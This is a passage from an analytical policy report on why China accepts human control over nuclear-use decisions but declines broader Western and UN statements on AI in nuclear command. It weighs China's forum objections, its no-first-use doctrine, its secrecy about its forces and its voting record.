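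In September, shortly before Xi's return visit, an unofficial group of American and Chinese security experts raised the issue of nuclear command again. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their main worry, that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists their proposals, which include red lines around nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

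The two sides adopted something like the hotline at the Washington summit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The published results did not include a red line around nuclear systems.

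China's account of the summit did contain a sentence on human control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes it as "AI must be kept under human control" and reads it as an echo of the Lima statement. The two are similar, but the presidents in Lima referred to a decision about nuclear weapons, whereas the Chinese government in Washington referred to AI in general, next to a promise to prevent its misuse and abuse. The new sentence could cover nuclear command, or it could mean only that companies should not lose control of their models.

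Lonergan regards the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures because neither has enforcement or verification. The Lima pledge also lacks both. The channel could still help in a nuclear crisis by giving a government that suspects a malfunction someone to call.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
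| Washington, September 2026 | AI must stay under human control | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | Human involvement in major military operations |

The accounts diverged further after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military or nuclear uses.

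A day later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described on television a much more specific agreement. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Xi accepted that, it would cover conventional as well as nuclear attacks, a much broader scope than Lima's.

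Bessent's wording might require a smaller human role than the Lima pledge. He spoke of humans being "involved" in decisions made by AI, which he called "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The presidents had spoken in Lima of human control, which is stronger. Bessent's remark also concerns the launch of an operation, so like the Lima pledge it does not cover the warning and analysis that come before a launch.

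Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was summarising a leaders' meeting in an interview, and the Chinese account does not confirm his wording. His remark is better evidence of what Washington thinks it obtained than of what Beijing promised. China's only confirmed commitment on human control of nuclear weapons is still the sentence from Lima.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for more than an hour. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that they discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine. The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers thus discussed nuclear weapons outside the P5 process, without France or the United Kingdom, the most consistent supporters of the broad wording among the five.

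Some analysts think this is a good moment for a further agreement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for cooperation than other AI or nuclear weapons issues. The centre has started a project to identify measures that Beijing might accept. It also notes obstacles, including China's missile test in the Pacific in July 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where their officials could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

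## The view that China objects to the authors and the forum

One explanation of China's wider record is that Beijing agrees that people must control nuclear weapons but will not endorse documents that a Western group has written outside the United Nations. This explanation starts from the fact that neither president in Lima had to accept a text that other governments had drafted.

Chinese officials do not appear to have given this objection as their reason for staying out of any particular statement, so readers have to piece the argument together from their papers and speeches, roughly as follows. All states should write the rules for military AI together, at the UN. The paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued in 2022 presents its authors as responsible while defending deterrence and the option of first use. The states with the largest arsenals should move before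 the others. And a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would reduce the danger more than a sentence about AI.

### Rules for military AI belong at the United Nations

China set out its doctrine on military AI more than seven months before the three-power statement, in a paper it submitted to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called for a "universal international regime" and opposed "drawing ideological lines". It also stated that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. Beijing therefore did not get the idea of human control from the Western text.

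A second text followed, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records that China's ambassador sent it to the UN Secretary-General within a week of Xi announcing it. In the initiative, China supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI and opposed "forming exclusive groups". That phrase gives the present view less support than it seems to, because it refers to groups that "obstruct other countries from developing AI", which suggests export controls and technology alliances more than summit declarations.

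*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, contains a passage that fits the summits much better. In it, the government wrote that the UN should play a "pivotal role" in outer space, cyberspace and AI, and that "discriminatory and exclusive" rules and codes of conduct from blocs of countries cannot replace universally accepted norms. The REAIM documents and the American declaration on military AI are codes of conduct started by Washington or governments friendly to it, although the white paper names neither.

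Chinese diplomats repeat the point at the UN. In *Statement at the General Debate by Mr. SUN Xiaobo*, Sun (2025) told the First Committee that the UN "should be the main platform" for discussing military AI. Sun returned to the subject in October 2026 and opposed "small circle" governance alliances, according to the 中国宁波网 news report *中国代表：日本已成为威胁地区和平稳定的突出因素* (2026).

An objection to the forum would be fair. The hosts of a REAIM summit decide whom to invite, and governments must accept or reject the whole text. In the General Assembly, any member can propose an amendment, and developing countries, whose voice China says it wants to strengthen, have the same vote as everyone else.

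The preference is also convenient for Beijing. Chinese diplomats told the First Committee that the conventional weapons treaty is "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). The parties to that treaty decide by consensus, so China can block any text there. It cannot do so in the General Assembly, where it abstained on a resolution drafted by Mexico, which is not part of a Western bloc. A call for "the UN" can mean either kind of body.

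China also does not insist on the UN alone. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, welcomed "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties" alongside the UN. The ministry wrote it in response to a General Assembly resolution sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM. China was therefore willing to take part in a process those two governments had started, once they had brought it to the UN. This supports the idea that Beijing cares about the forum, and counts somewhat against the idea that it cares who drafts the statements.

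The closest China has come to giving an official reason for not endorsing a summit text was in 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, on the A Coruña summit, translates a Chinese statement that calls for support for the UN "in playing its due role" and for standards based on broad consensus. But China had used almost the same phrases in its April 2025 submission, when there was nothing to endorse. They may explain the decision in A Coruña, or they may be standard Chinese diplomatic language on military AI.

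Beijing may soon have a better chance to show how much the forum matters to it. In October 2026 the UN launched its own initiative on the military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

### Who counts as responsible

A government that signed the three-power statement would accept the Western list of "responsible practices" as a definition of responsibility, along with the statement's defence of deterrence.

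China defines responsible nuclear behaviour differently. In its *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked nuclear-weapon states to "adopt a responsible nuclear strategy" and, in the same sentence, to discuss no first use, a joint statement on it and a treaty. By that standard, the three states that wrote the 2022 paper fall short of the "responsible practices" in its title. When State Department official Paul Dean invited China in May 2024 to match the Western commitment, he called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to The News International. A Chinese official could take this as an invitation to join late and be judged by others.

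The best evidence of the mood in Beijing before the Seoul summit is Shen (2024), *Remarks by Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Side Event*, delivered for China six weeks earlier at a Geneva meeting on nuclear risk reduction. Shen said that China does not deny the importance of "guardrails", the American term for arrangements that keep a crisis from escalating, but called it hypocritical to create crises and then ask for guardrails to manage them. Shen also warned that some countries were promoting risk reduction to "shift the topic" and escape their duty to disarm.

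Shen did not mention AI, but it is reasonable to apply the complaint to the human-control sentence, since the Western governments had listed that sentence as a risk-reduction measure. The complaint fits the 2022 paper, which a state could only accept as a whole, better than it fits the Seoul Blueprint, whose nuclear clause does not defend deterrence and ends by recalling the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The word "responsible" cannot have been the obstacle in Seoul, because China has urged a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI since 2021.

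### The largest arsenals first

In its white paper, China assigns "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament to the countries with the most nuclear weapons, meaning the United States and Russia. China says these two should make deep cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding, and that the other nuclear-weapon states should join when conditions are ripe. Sun told the NPT parties in July 2024 that demanding the same disarmament obligations of countries whose forces differ so much was "unfair and unreasonable".

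The difference in arsenal size gives this argument some weight. The last treaty between Washington and Moscow let each deploy 1,550 strategic warheads. The Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* reports that in 2024 the US Defense Department put China's total at about 500, rising to 1,000 by 2030. As China's arsenal grows, Washington finds the argument less persuasive every year.

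The Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament (CPAPD), which describes itself as China's largest non-governmental peace organisation, made the same case just before the 2026 review conference. Its *Stance on Nuclear Disarmament and the NPT Review Conference* (2026) asks the countries with the largest arsenals for "drastic and substantive reductions", and the rest of the sentence follows the white paper almost word for word. The association is therefore poor evidence of independent opinion in China. The document does not mention AI or human control.

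The order in which states disarm has less bearing on human control than any other part of the argument. It matters for disarmament because a state with few weapons gives up more security by cutting early. But a state with 500 warheads gives up no more than a state with 5,000 by pledging that a person will decide whether to use them. China has also made joint nuclear pledges without waiting for any state to cut its arsenal, in the five leaders' statement of January 2022 and again in Lima.

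The remaining argument is that if the United States can win praise for a sentence about AI while it modernises its whole arsenal and builds missile defences, Chinese diplomats have a reason not to help. That would explain some reluctance to join a Western campaign, but not a belief that the sentence is wrong.

### No first use as the better pledge

China adopted no first use on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, and has tried for decades to persuade others to do the same. In January 1994 it sent a draft treaty to the other four nuclear-weapon states, and later that year it exchanged a no-first-use pledge with Russia. The United States agreed only to a 1998 declaration that neither country would target the other.

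The latest version is the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). China proposed a treaty among the five nuclear-weapon states or, failing that, a political statement, and provided draft elements. Each party would agree not to use nuclear weapons first against another party "at any time and under any circumstances", and to support a further treaty protecting states without nuclear weapons. The treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, but a party could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The draft elements include no verification measures and do not mention AI.

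Shen called no first use "the most effective measure to reduce nuclear risks". Chinese officials could make a stronger case for this claim by applying it to AI. In the earlier example of a false missile warning, a pledge of human control would not prevent disaster, because a person still gives the order. A state that waits for a nuclear explosion on its territory before it responds cannot start a war over a false warning, however bad its software is. The Chinese papers on no first use do not make this argument, which is a little surprising because it would serve Beijing well.

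How well a no-first-use pledge protects against false alarms depends on how the government interprets it. A government that considers itself attacked as soon as its sensors report a launch could fire in response to a false alarm and still claim to have honoured the pledge. The pledge also does not rule out automatic retaliation against a real attack, with no human decision. Pledges of no first use and of human control guard against different failures, and a government could make both.

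China's own proposal also weakens another of its arguments. Since 2023 it has told NPT parties that there are "no universally applicable measures" for reducing nuclear risks because nuclear-weapon states differ so much, yet its proposed treaty would bind all five to one sentence without reservations. Most likely, China accepts uniform promises about policy but rejects uniform demands that affect its forces. It wrote in the white paper that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present. If so, China would accept a pledge about who decides on nuclear use, as it did in Lima, but not a demand for human involvement in warning and communications.

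The other difficulty with this view is that China's position on forums depends on the subject. China offered to discuss the no-first-use treaty among the five powers, so it is willing to negotiate a nuclear pledge in a small group that includes three Western governments. For military AI, it insists on universal participation. A pledge on AI in nuclear command belongs to both subjects, so Beijing can choose whichever rule suits it.

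No first use has support well beyond China. According to Salisbury CND (2026), a British disarmament group, the first draft of the 2026 review conference's final document asked all nuclear-weapon states to declare it. At a preparatory meeting a year earlier, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused countries under American nuclear protection of "distorting and belittling" the policy. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are very unlikely to accept it, given their own policies on first use. China's position dates from 1964, so it did not invent the policy to avoid a question about AI, though a sceptic can still say that Beijing answers a modest request with one it knows its rivals will refuse.

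### Which Chinese texts cover nuclear weapons

If China accepts human control of nuclear weapons and objects only to the authors and the forum, its own documents should contain that principle, but they mostly contain a more general one.

| Text | Words on human control | Human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper on military AI, December 2021 | "Relevant weapon systems" must be under human control | Implied at most |
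| Paper on nuclear risk reduction, August 2023 | None, but states should avoid accidental or unauthorised launches | Implied at most |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Implied at most |
| No-first-use initiative, July 2024 | None | Absent |
| Chinese account of the Lima meeting, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Stated outright, with the United States |
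| Submission on military AI, April 2025 | "Relevant weapon systems" must be under human control | Implied at most |
| Sun's speech to the First Committee, October 2025 | None | Absent |
| White paper on arms control, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" are under human control | Implied at most |
| CPAPD paper, April 2026 | None | Absent |
| National report to the NPT conference, April 2026 | Recalls the Lima pledge | Stated outright |

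China does not define "relevant weapon systems" in any of these texts. It first used the phrase in talks on autonomous conventional weapons. The phrase could well cover a nuclear missile with AI in its guidance. But a program that sorts radar tracks in a warning centre is not a weapon, so even a broad reading leaves out much of nuclear command.

In March 2026, Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin came closer to addressing what shapes a leader's choice, which the broad wording covers and the Lima pledge does not. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang was answering a question about American demands that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes Jiang as objecting to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions". However,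 Jiang was criticising Washington, and did not mention nuclear weapons or commit China to anything.

At the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Xi told Trump that AI should always remain under human control. China had addressed a nearly identical phrase to AI developers in its 2023 initiative, so Xi's remark is probably better read as standard Chinese language about AI in general than as a new nuclear commitment.

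### Whether China has made the pledge in its own words

The main objection to this view is that a government that holds the principle but dislikes other people's texts can write its own, without a summit, co-author or vote. Dean more or less invited China to do this in May 2024. The Chinese defence ministry did not immediately answer a request for comment. Two weeks later Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China had declined a follow-on meeting and given no substantive response to American proposals on risk reduction.

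China has made unilateral pledges about nuclear weapons, so it cannot claim to avoid such pledges. In 1964 it promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and unconditionally promised not to use or threaten to use them against states that have none.

China could reply that copying an American statement at America's request would make the principle look American. That is a good reason to refuse Dean's invitation, but China could still affirm the principle in its own words and on a date it chose. It could also argue that a pledge is unnecessary because its nuclear forces act only on the orders of the Central Military Commission. The white paper describes that system, along with the laws and technical safeguards against unauthorised launch, but describing the current chain of command does not commit China to keeping it.

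The most substantial reply is that China has already affirmed human control of nuclear weapons, first in its own account of the Lima meeting and again in its national report of April 2026.

This reply is nearly right, but in both documents China was reporting what two presidents had agreed. It has not issued a standalone declaration promising all states that a human will decide on any use of its nuclear weapons. It had two good opportunities to do so. The white paper, published four days before the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, has a chapter on nuclear arms control and a passage on military AI in the next chapter, but neither mentions the Lima pledge. At the First Committee in October 2026, Sun listed human control first among four principles for military AI but, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), applied it only to "relevant weapons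 systems".

Perry World House finds that governments in general have disavowed the idea of a machine that launches nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing it, so China is not alone in stopping short of a formal commitment. But the three Western powers have published human control as their own national policy, while China has published it as something it once agreed with the United States. An objection to authors and forums can explain China's absence from the Western texts but not this difference, since China would have written a statement of its own policy alone.

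## The view that China is keeping its options and its systems undisclosed

China has not published its own policy on human control of nuclear weapons, so it is probably concerned with the content of the Western texts as well as who wrote them and in which forums. It may want to stay free to use AI in warning, assessment and communications, which the broad and systems wordings could restrict. Or it may not want to describe its nuclear command to outsiders, whether or not that command uses AI. Either motive would lead China to accept the Lima sentence and decline the rest, so the two are easy to confuse. They are distinct, though, because a government could automate its systems while being open about its doctrine, or keep its systems secret without using any AI.

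### Why China might want AI in its warning systems

For decades China relied on a small force that would survive an attack and then strike back, but that force has grown quickly. Zhang (2026) estimates in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, and has about 620 today. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 600, with more in production.

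Zhang also counts some 320 missile silos that China has built in three desert fields since 2020. Satellites can photograph silos, and an enemy can aim at them. China can protect the missiles inside by building more silos than an attacker can destroy, or by launching before the enemy's warheads land.

American officials think China is preparing to launch its missiles before an incoming strike lands. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), a report it sends to Congress each year, the U.S. Department of Defense calls this "early warning counterstrike" and describes it as similar to launch on warning. It lists three developments. China has added satellites with infrared sensors, which can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably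 confirm the satellites' alerts. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to do to launch before impact.

If an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, an alert in the fourth minute leaves about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, brief the leadership, decide, send the order and fire. Software that merges satellite and radar data could save some of that time. The broad wording would require human involvement in any of these steps critical to informing or carrying out the decision.

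China may also have more reason to fear missing an attack, because a country with a few hundred warheads might not be able to lose many of them and still retaliate, as one with thousands could. Su and colleagues observe that fear of missing a fast or stealthy attack can lead states to adopt AI more widely and quickly. They also warn that a state worried about falling behind technologically might adopt launch on warning to preserve its deterrent.

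### What the evidence on Chinese systems supports

The most thorough public survey is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It compares official documents with technical, press and industry reports. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength.

| Claim about China | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
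|---|---|---|
| It is improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" | White paper of November 2025 | Official |
| Its nuclear forces act on the orders of the Central Military Commission | White paper and the April 2026 report to the NPT conference | Official |
| Orders would probably go straight from the Commission to launch units | A study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, which Saalman cites | Inferred |
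| It is working towards launching before incoming warheads land | U.S. Department of Defense | Inferred |
| A state missile company has worked since 2015 on deep learning that combines data from several radars | A Chinese newspaper, which Saalman cites | Press report on research |
| Air force researchers have developed AI to predict the course of hypersonic missiles | A Hong Kong newspaper, which Saalman cites | Press report on research |
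| AI identifies small objects in images from a commercial satellite with 95 per cent precision | Saalman | Press or industry report |

Saalman's survey cites no official Chinese statement that AI is already part of the country's nuclear command systems. It relies on Chinese academics on that subject, and says AI "would ostensibly" benefit the rocket force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. Much of the technical work is on conventional or civilian equipment. In 2022, for example, a Chinese satellite with AI tracked an American aircraft carrier. The same skills could help a nuclear warning centre, but this work does not show that anyone has applied them there.

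The American account of early warning counterstrike has a different weakness. It uses "probably" or "likely" for nearly every step and does not mention AI. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence, adds that many of the report's data points stop in late 2024 or early 2025. The white paper does confirm that China wants better warning and a quicker response. But Beijing has not declared that it would fire before a nuclear explosion on its territory, and doing so would be in tension with its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

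Chinese specialists have written more freely about AI than officials have. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) translates and annotates their work. One article describes three ways of combining AI with nuclear weapons: analysing intelligence and helping commanders decide, improving command systems, and developing more autonomous launchers. According to another, such launchers are technically achievable, and the main obstacles are their reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's own trust in them.

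Some of these writers think AI would make nuclear forces safer. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Others are worried. One text notes that automated warning makes false alarms harder for people to catch, and another notes that an enemy could corrupt the data used to train a warning program.

These writings show that Chinese analysts are interested in the subject, but not that China has a programme. Two Chinese military analysts took their list of nuclear uses for AI from an article by James Johnson, a Western scholar. Another Chinese text states that the main nuclear-armed states had not yet openly promoted AI in their nuclear combat systems. Chinese specialists read American literature closely, so a Chinese article on AI in nuclear command may describe what its author thinks the United States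 will do.

The best support in the literature for the idea that China wants freedom to automate comes from its specialists, including some military officers. They accept human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but see uses for AI in most of the steps around it. Su and Yuan thought Beijing was unlikely to propose any regulation restricting military AI, given how quickly China was adding AI to its military systems.

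### Would the wider wordings really restrict China?

None of the texts forbids AI in nuclear command, and resolution 80/23 expressly covers systems that include it. A missile-warning program would comply with the broad wording if officers could examine and overrule its output.

The United States already combines AI support for nuclear decisions with a commitment to human control. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which would carry out an American nuclear order, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same statement, quoted by Saalman, he promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. His promise is nearly the same as the broad wording, which France and the United Kingdom also adopted. Research for the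 European Leadership Network in 2023 found that specialists in both of those countries saw value in AI for warning and decision support.

If China read the sentence as Cotton does, it would give up little. If officers spent one minute checking the machine's work at each of three critical steps, they would use three of the 26 minutes in the example above. China's forces probably need people at those points anyway, since the Communist Party has always insisted on tight control of its nuclear weapons.

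A Chinese planner could answer that China cannot rely on the American interpretation, because the three Western powers wrote the sentence and can decide for themselves what it permits. If China joined now, its critics would apply their own interpretation whenever its forces bought a new warning system. The planner might also expect missiles to become faster and harder to track, so that a human check that is practical today could be too slow in fifteen years. Mennesson and Harjani expect China to avoid any position that restricts its military modernisation.

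This view explains caution, but all five nuclear-weapon states share that caution. The other four voted against the systems wording, while China only abstained. If China valued the freedom to automate more than the United States or Russia did, it would have had more reason than they did to vote no. The abstention does not rule the motive out, because China might have wanted to avoid offending Mexico and the resolution's other supporters. But the motive does not explain why China acted differently from governments that accepted the broad wording and were more hostile to the resolution.

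Launch on warning gives China a better reason than AI does to be wary of these statements. A government that promised human control of all actions informing the decision to use nuclear weapons would invite questions about what those actions are and how long they take. Honest answers might reveal whether China plans to launch before a nuclear weapon has hit it. Beijing may therefore be protecting an undeclared posture, even if everyone in its chain of command has as much control as the Western texts require.

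### Secrecy as protection for a smaller force

Outside specialists regard the survival of China's nuclear forces as central to its strategy. *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the key to a strategy of "assured retaliation" with a limited force. China's deterrent fails if an enemy believes it could destroy nearly all of China's missiles in a first strike and intercept the rest. Secrecy is an inexpensive way to make an enemy less sure that it could do this.

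China benefits, for example, from not disclosing which of its missile silos are loaded. The US Department of Defense thinks China has loaded more than 100 of them. If Zhang's total of 320 is right, up to two-thirds may have been empty when the department made its estimate. An attacker who did not know which ones held missiles would have to target all of them.

Zhang argues that China is expanding its nuclear force mainly because it fears the force could not survive American missile defences and weapons able to strike Chinese launchers. On this account, secrecy and expansion both serve to protect the force. In the 1980s China built its force against the Soviet Union and had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary and judged the existing force inadequate.

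AI makes the problem worse for a country that hides its launchers. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarises, two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that AI can do harm just by weakening confidence that a country could retaliate, even if it does not destroy the basis of deterrence. They cited Chinese and Russian fears that the United States would learn to track mobile missile launchers. They suggested attacking the enemy's detection equipment, fooling its AI with misleading data, and deceiving the enemy in other ways. All of these work better if the enemy does not know how Chinese forces hide, move and communicate.

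Information about human control could be sensitive for similar reasons. Suppose China announced that officers must match every satellite alert with a radar track before they inform the leadership. This would be a sensible safeguard, but announcing it would show an enemy that blinding the radars might delay Chinese retaliation until it was too late. Governments with larger forces and more radars run the same risk, but they can better withstand the loss of one link.

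### China's argument on transparency at the United Nations

China stated its official position on 30 October 2025 in the General Assembly's First Committee, when it explained why it would vote against L.4, Japan's annual draft resolution on nuclear disarmament. Japan had strengthened the draft's language on the transparency and accountability of nuclear-weapon states.

According to the machine-generated UN transcript, China's representative complained that some countries were trying to turn transparency measures into "uniform standards", which simplified complex security issues and was not feasible. The representative argued that because states differ in the size of their nuclear forces, their nuclear policies and their security environments, governments should accept that states will also differ in how transparent they are and what they choose to disclose. The representative also said each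 state should take transparency measures voluntarily and according to its own conditions.

China also objected to a new phrase in the draft about the three states with the largest nuclear arsenals. The representative said it departed from international consensus and would help "a certain nuclear superpower", evidently the United States, to shirk its duty to disarm. China justifies its reticence about its nuclear forces partly by their small size, and that justification weakens if other governments begin to group it with the United States and Russia. China still has far fewer warheads than either. Mennesson and Harjani put the United States at about 3,700 warheads and Russia at about 4,300.

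Resolution 80/23 raised the same issue more mildly by urging nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming human control. At the same meeting, Australia explained its support for Mexico's draft, which it welcomed partly as a sign that other countries still expected transparency on nuclear policies and doctrines. About 15 minutes later, China's representative gave the speech on Japan's draft. The next day China abstained on the AI resolution, saying parts of it touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command systems.

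China did not connect the two drafts, but the same reasoning fits both. The AI resolution asked all the nuclear-weapon states for the same kind of publication, on a subject that China considers sensitive. What the representative had said about uniform standards would have been grounds to withhold support. But the request was much gentler than Japan's, because it made an exception for national security and reporting was voluntary. That may be why China abstained on the AI resolution and voted against Japan's.

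The argument's weakness is that the Assembly asked for a policy, which China says it is willing to disclose, as it has done with no first use. Promising that people will control warning and launch systems would not reveal the location of any missile. The three Western powers have publicly made such a promise for four years without saying which of their actions they regard as critical.

Secrecy therefore better explains why China would avoid follow-up questions than why it avoids affirming human control. Such questions are a real prospect, though, and in May 2026 China helped block the plan for regular question sessions at NPT review conferences. If China expects a commitment to lead to questions, it may decide not to make one.

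China does share some information. Before it fired an unarmed long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, it notified the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, according to the US Department of Defense. It did not notify Japan or the Philippines. China and Russia also have an agreement to notify each other of some missile and space launches. American officials welcomed the 2024 notice and pressed for a regular arrangement, without success. This behaviour is consistent with the principle China stated at the UN, that it discloses information at its own discretion.

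### What American officials object to

The US Department of Defense told Congress that China had shown no willingness to advance discussions of nuclear risk reduction, either with Washington or among the five nuclear-weapon states, except by affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The department complained that Beijing cites its no-first-use policy and American policy on Taiwan as reasons not to discuss in depth how to prevent an accidental nuclear war. It also wrote that China repeats its no-first-use pledge when questioned about the lack of transparency over its growing arsenal.

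The complaint describes the record fairly, since China did suspend its arms control consultations with the United States. But it comes from a rival of China that has itself become less open. The Trump administration issued no nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is unclear whether the 2022 review's commitment to human control still stands as written. Saalman nevertheless finds that the United States publishes far more than China about AI and nuclear weapons.

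Reticence also has disadvantages for China. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), published by the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, attributes some US officials' worst-case assumptions to uncertainty about China's growing force. These officials suspect that China has abandoned no first use and wants as many weapons as the United States. The center considers this possible but not necessarily the most likely outcome. If Zhang is right that American defences and strike weapons drive the Chinese build-up, secrecy may encourage the United States to build more of these systems.

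### How much China's silence reveals

Mennesson and Harjani found nothing on nuclear command in the recent AI policies of either the United States or China. They asked whether this was due to inattention or deliberate ambiguity, but did not choose between the two. Nobody has concluded from the American AI Action Plan alone that the United States wants machines to run its warning system, and the same caution should apply to China's plan, which does not mention military AI.

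A third possibility is that many of the people who speak for China do not know the answer. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* reports an observation by Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, in his review essay *The Bomb Is Back* (China Books Review, 2026). He says that many officials and specialists in China, even at senior levels, do not know their government's nuclear strategy. If that is true of senior officials, it is probably true of the diplomats who handle summit declarations and UN drafts. Diplomats who do not know what software the rocket force uses cannot safely endorse a statement about it, and calling the subject sensitive lets them avoid finding out. Zhao's observation also makes the academic literature weaker evidence, because the specialists who write it may know little more about the actual systems than foreign readers do.

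Changes in official wording are also hard to interpret. In February 2026 Saalman noted that China's latest white paper had gone back to human control of "relevant weapon systems" and left out the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. Saalman took this as a sign that China's position was ambiguous and liable to change. Two months later the Foreign Ministry included the Lima sentence in its report to the NPT conference. The ministry may have been responding to outside criticism, or the white paper's drafters may have copied older language.

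## The view that nuclear powers settle such pledges among themselves

Any state with nuclear weapons might want to keep its command systems secret and its options open. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for resolution 80/23. China may therefore be acting mostly as other nuclear powers do. Each wants to control the wording of its commitments and would rather discuss it with other nuclear powers than with the whole United Nations.

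The explanations of vote are the best evidence for this view. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states explained their votes on the text, and five of those seven affirmed that people must control or decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of delegations that gave explanations.

| State | Vote | Position on human control | Stated reason for not supporting the text |
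|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Repeated the broad wording | Too little on the benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Said the term has no agreed meaning | Premature, and mainly a matter for states with nuclear weapons |
| India | Abstained | Humans would decide on nuclear use | Unclear concepts, and possible benefits of AI |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Only humans should decide on nuclear use | Ignores other risks and differences in disclosure |

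### Accepting the principle and declining the text

A French diplomat spoke for the three Western powers after the committee vote, and the official text, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), has only three sentences on the resolution. The three governments said that they had not been able to support it, that it did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and that they maintained their "long-standing commitment" to the broad wording. Mennesson and Harjani describe the complaint as being about benefits for nuclear command systems, but the three governments referred to AI applications in general.

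A lack of balance is a weak reason to vote no. Australia, Japan and Switzerland made similar complaints, yet Australia and Switzerland voted yes and Japan abstained. The Western powers probably had another, unstated objection. Their own pledge concerns "sovereign decisions", which leaves each government to judge how it keeps the promise, whereas the Assembly made a demand and asked for published policies.

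The joint statement also shows that the Trump administration still supported the broad wording in October 2025, even though the Assembly did not credit the United States with it.

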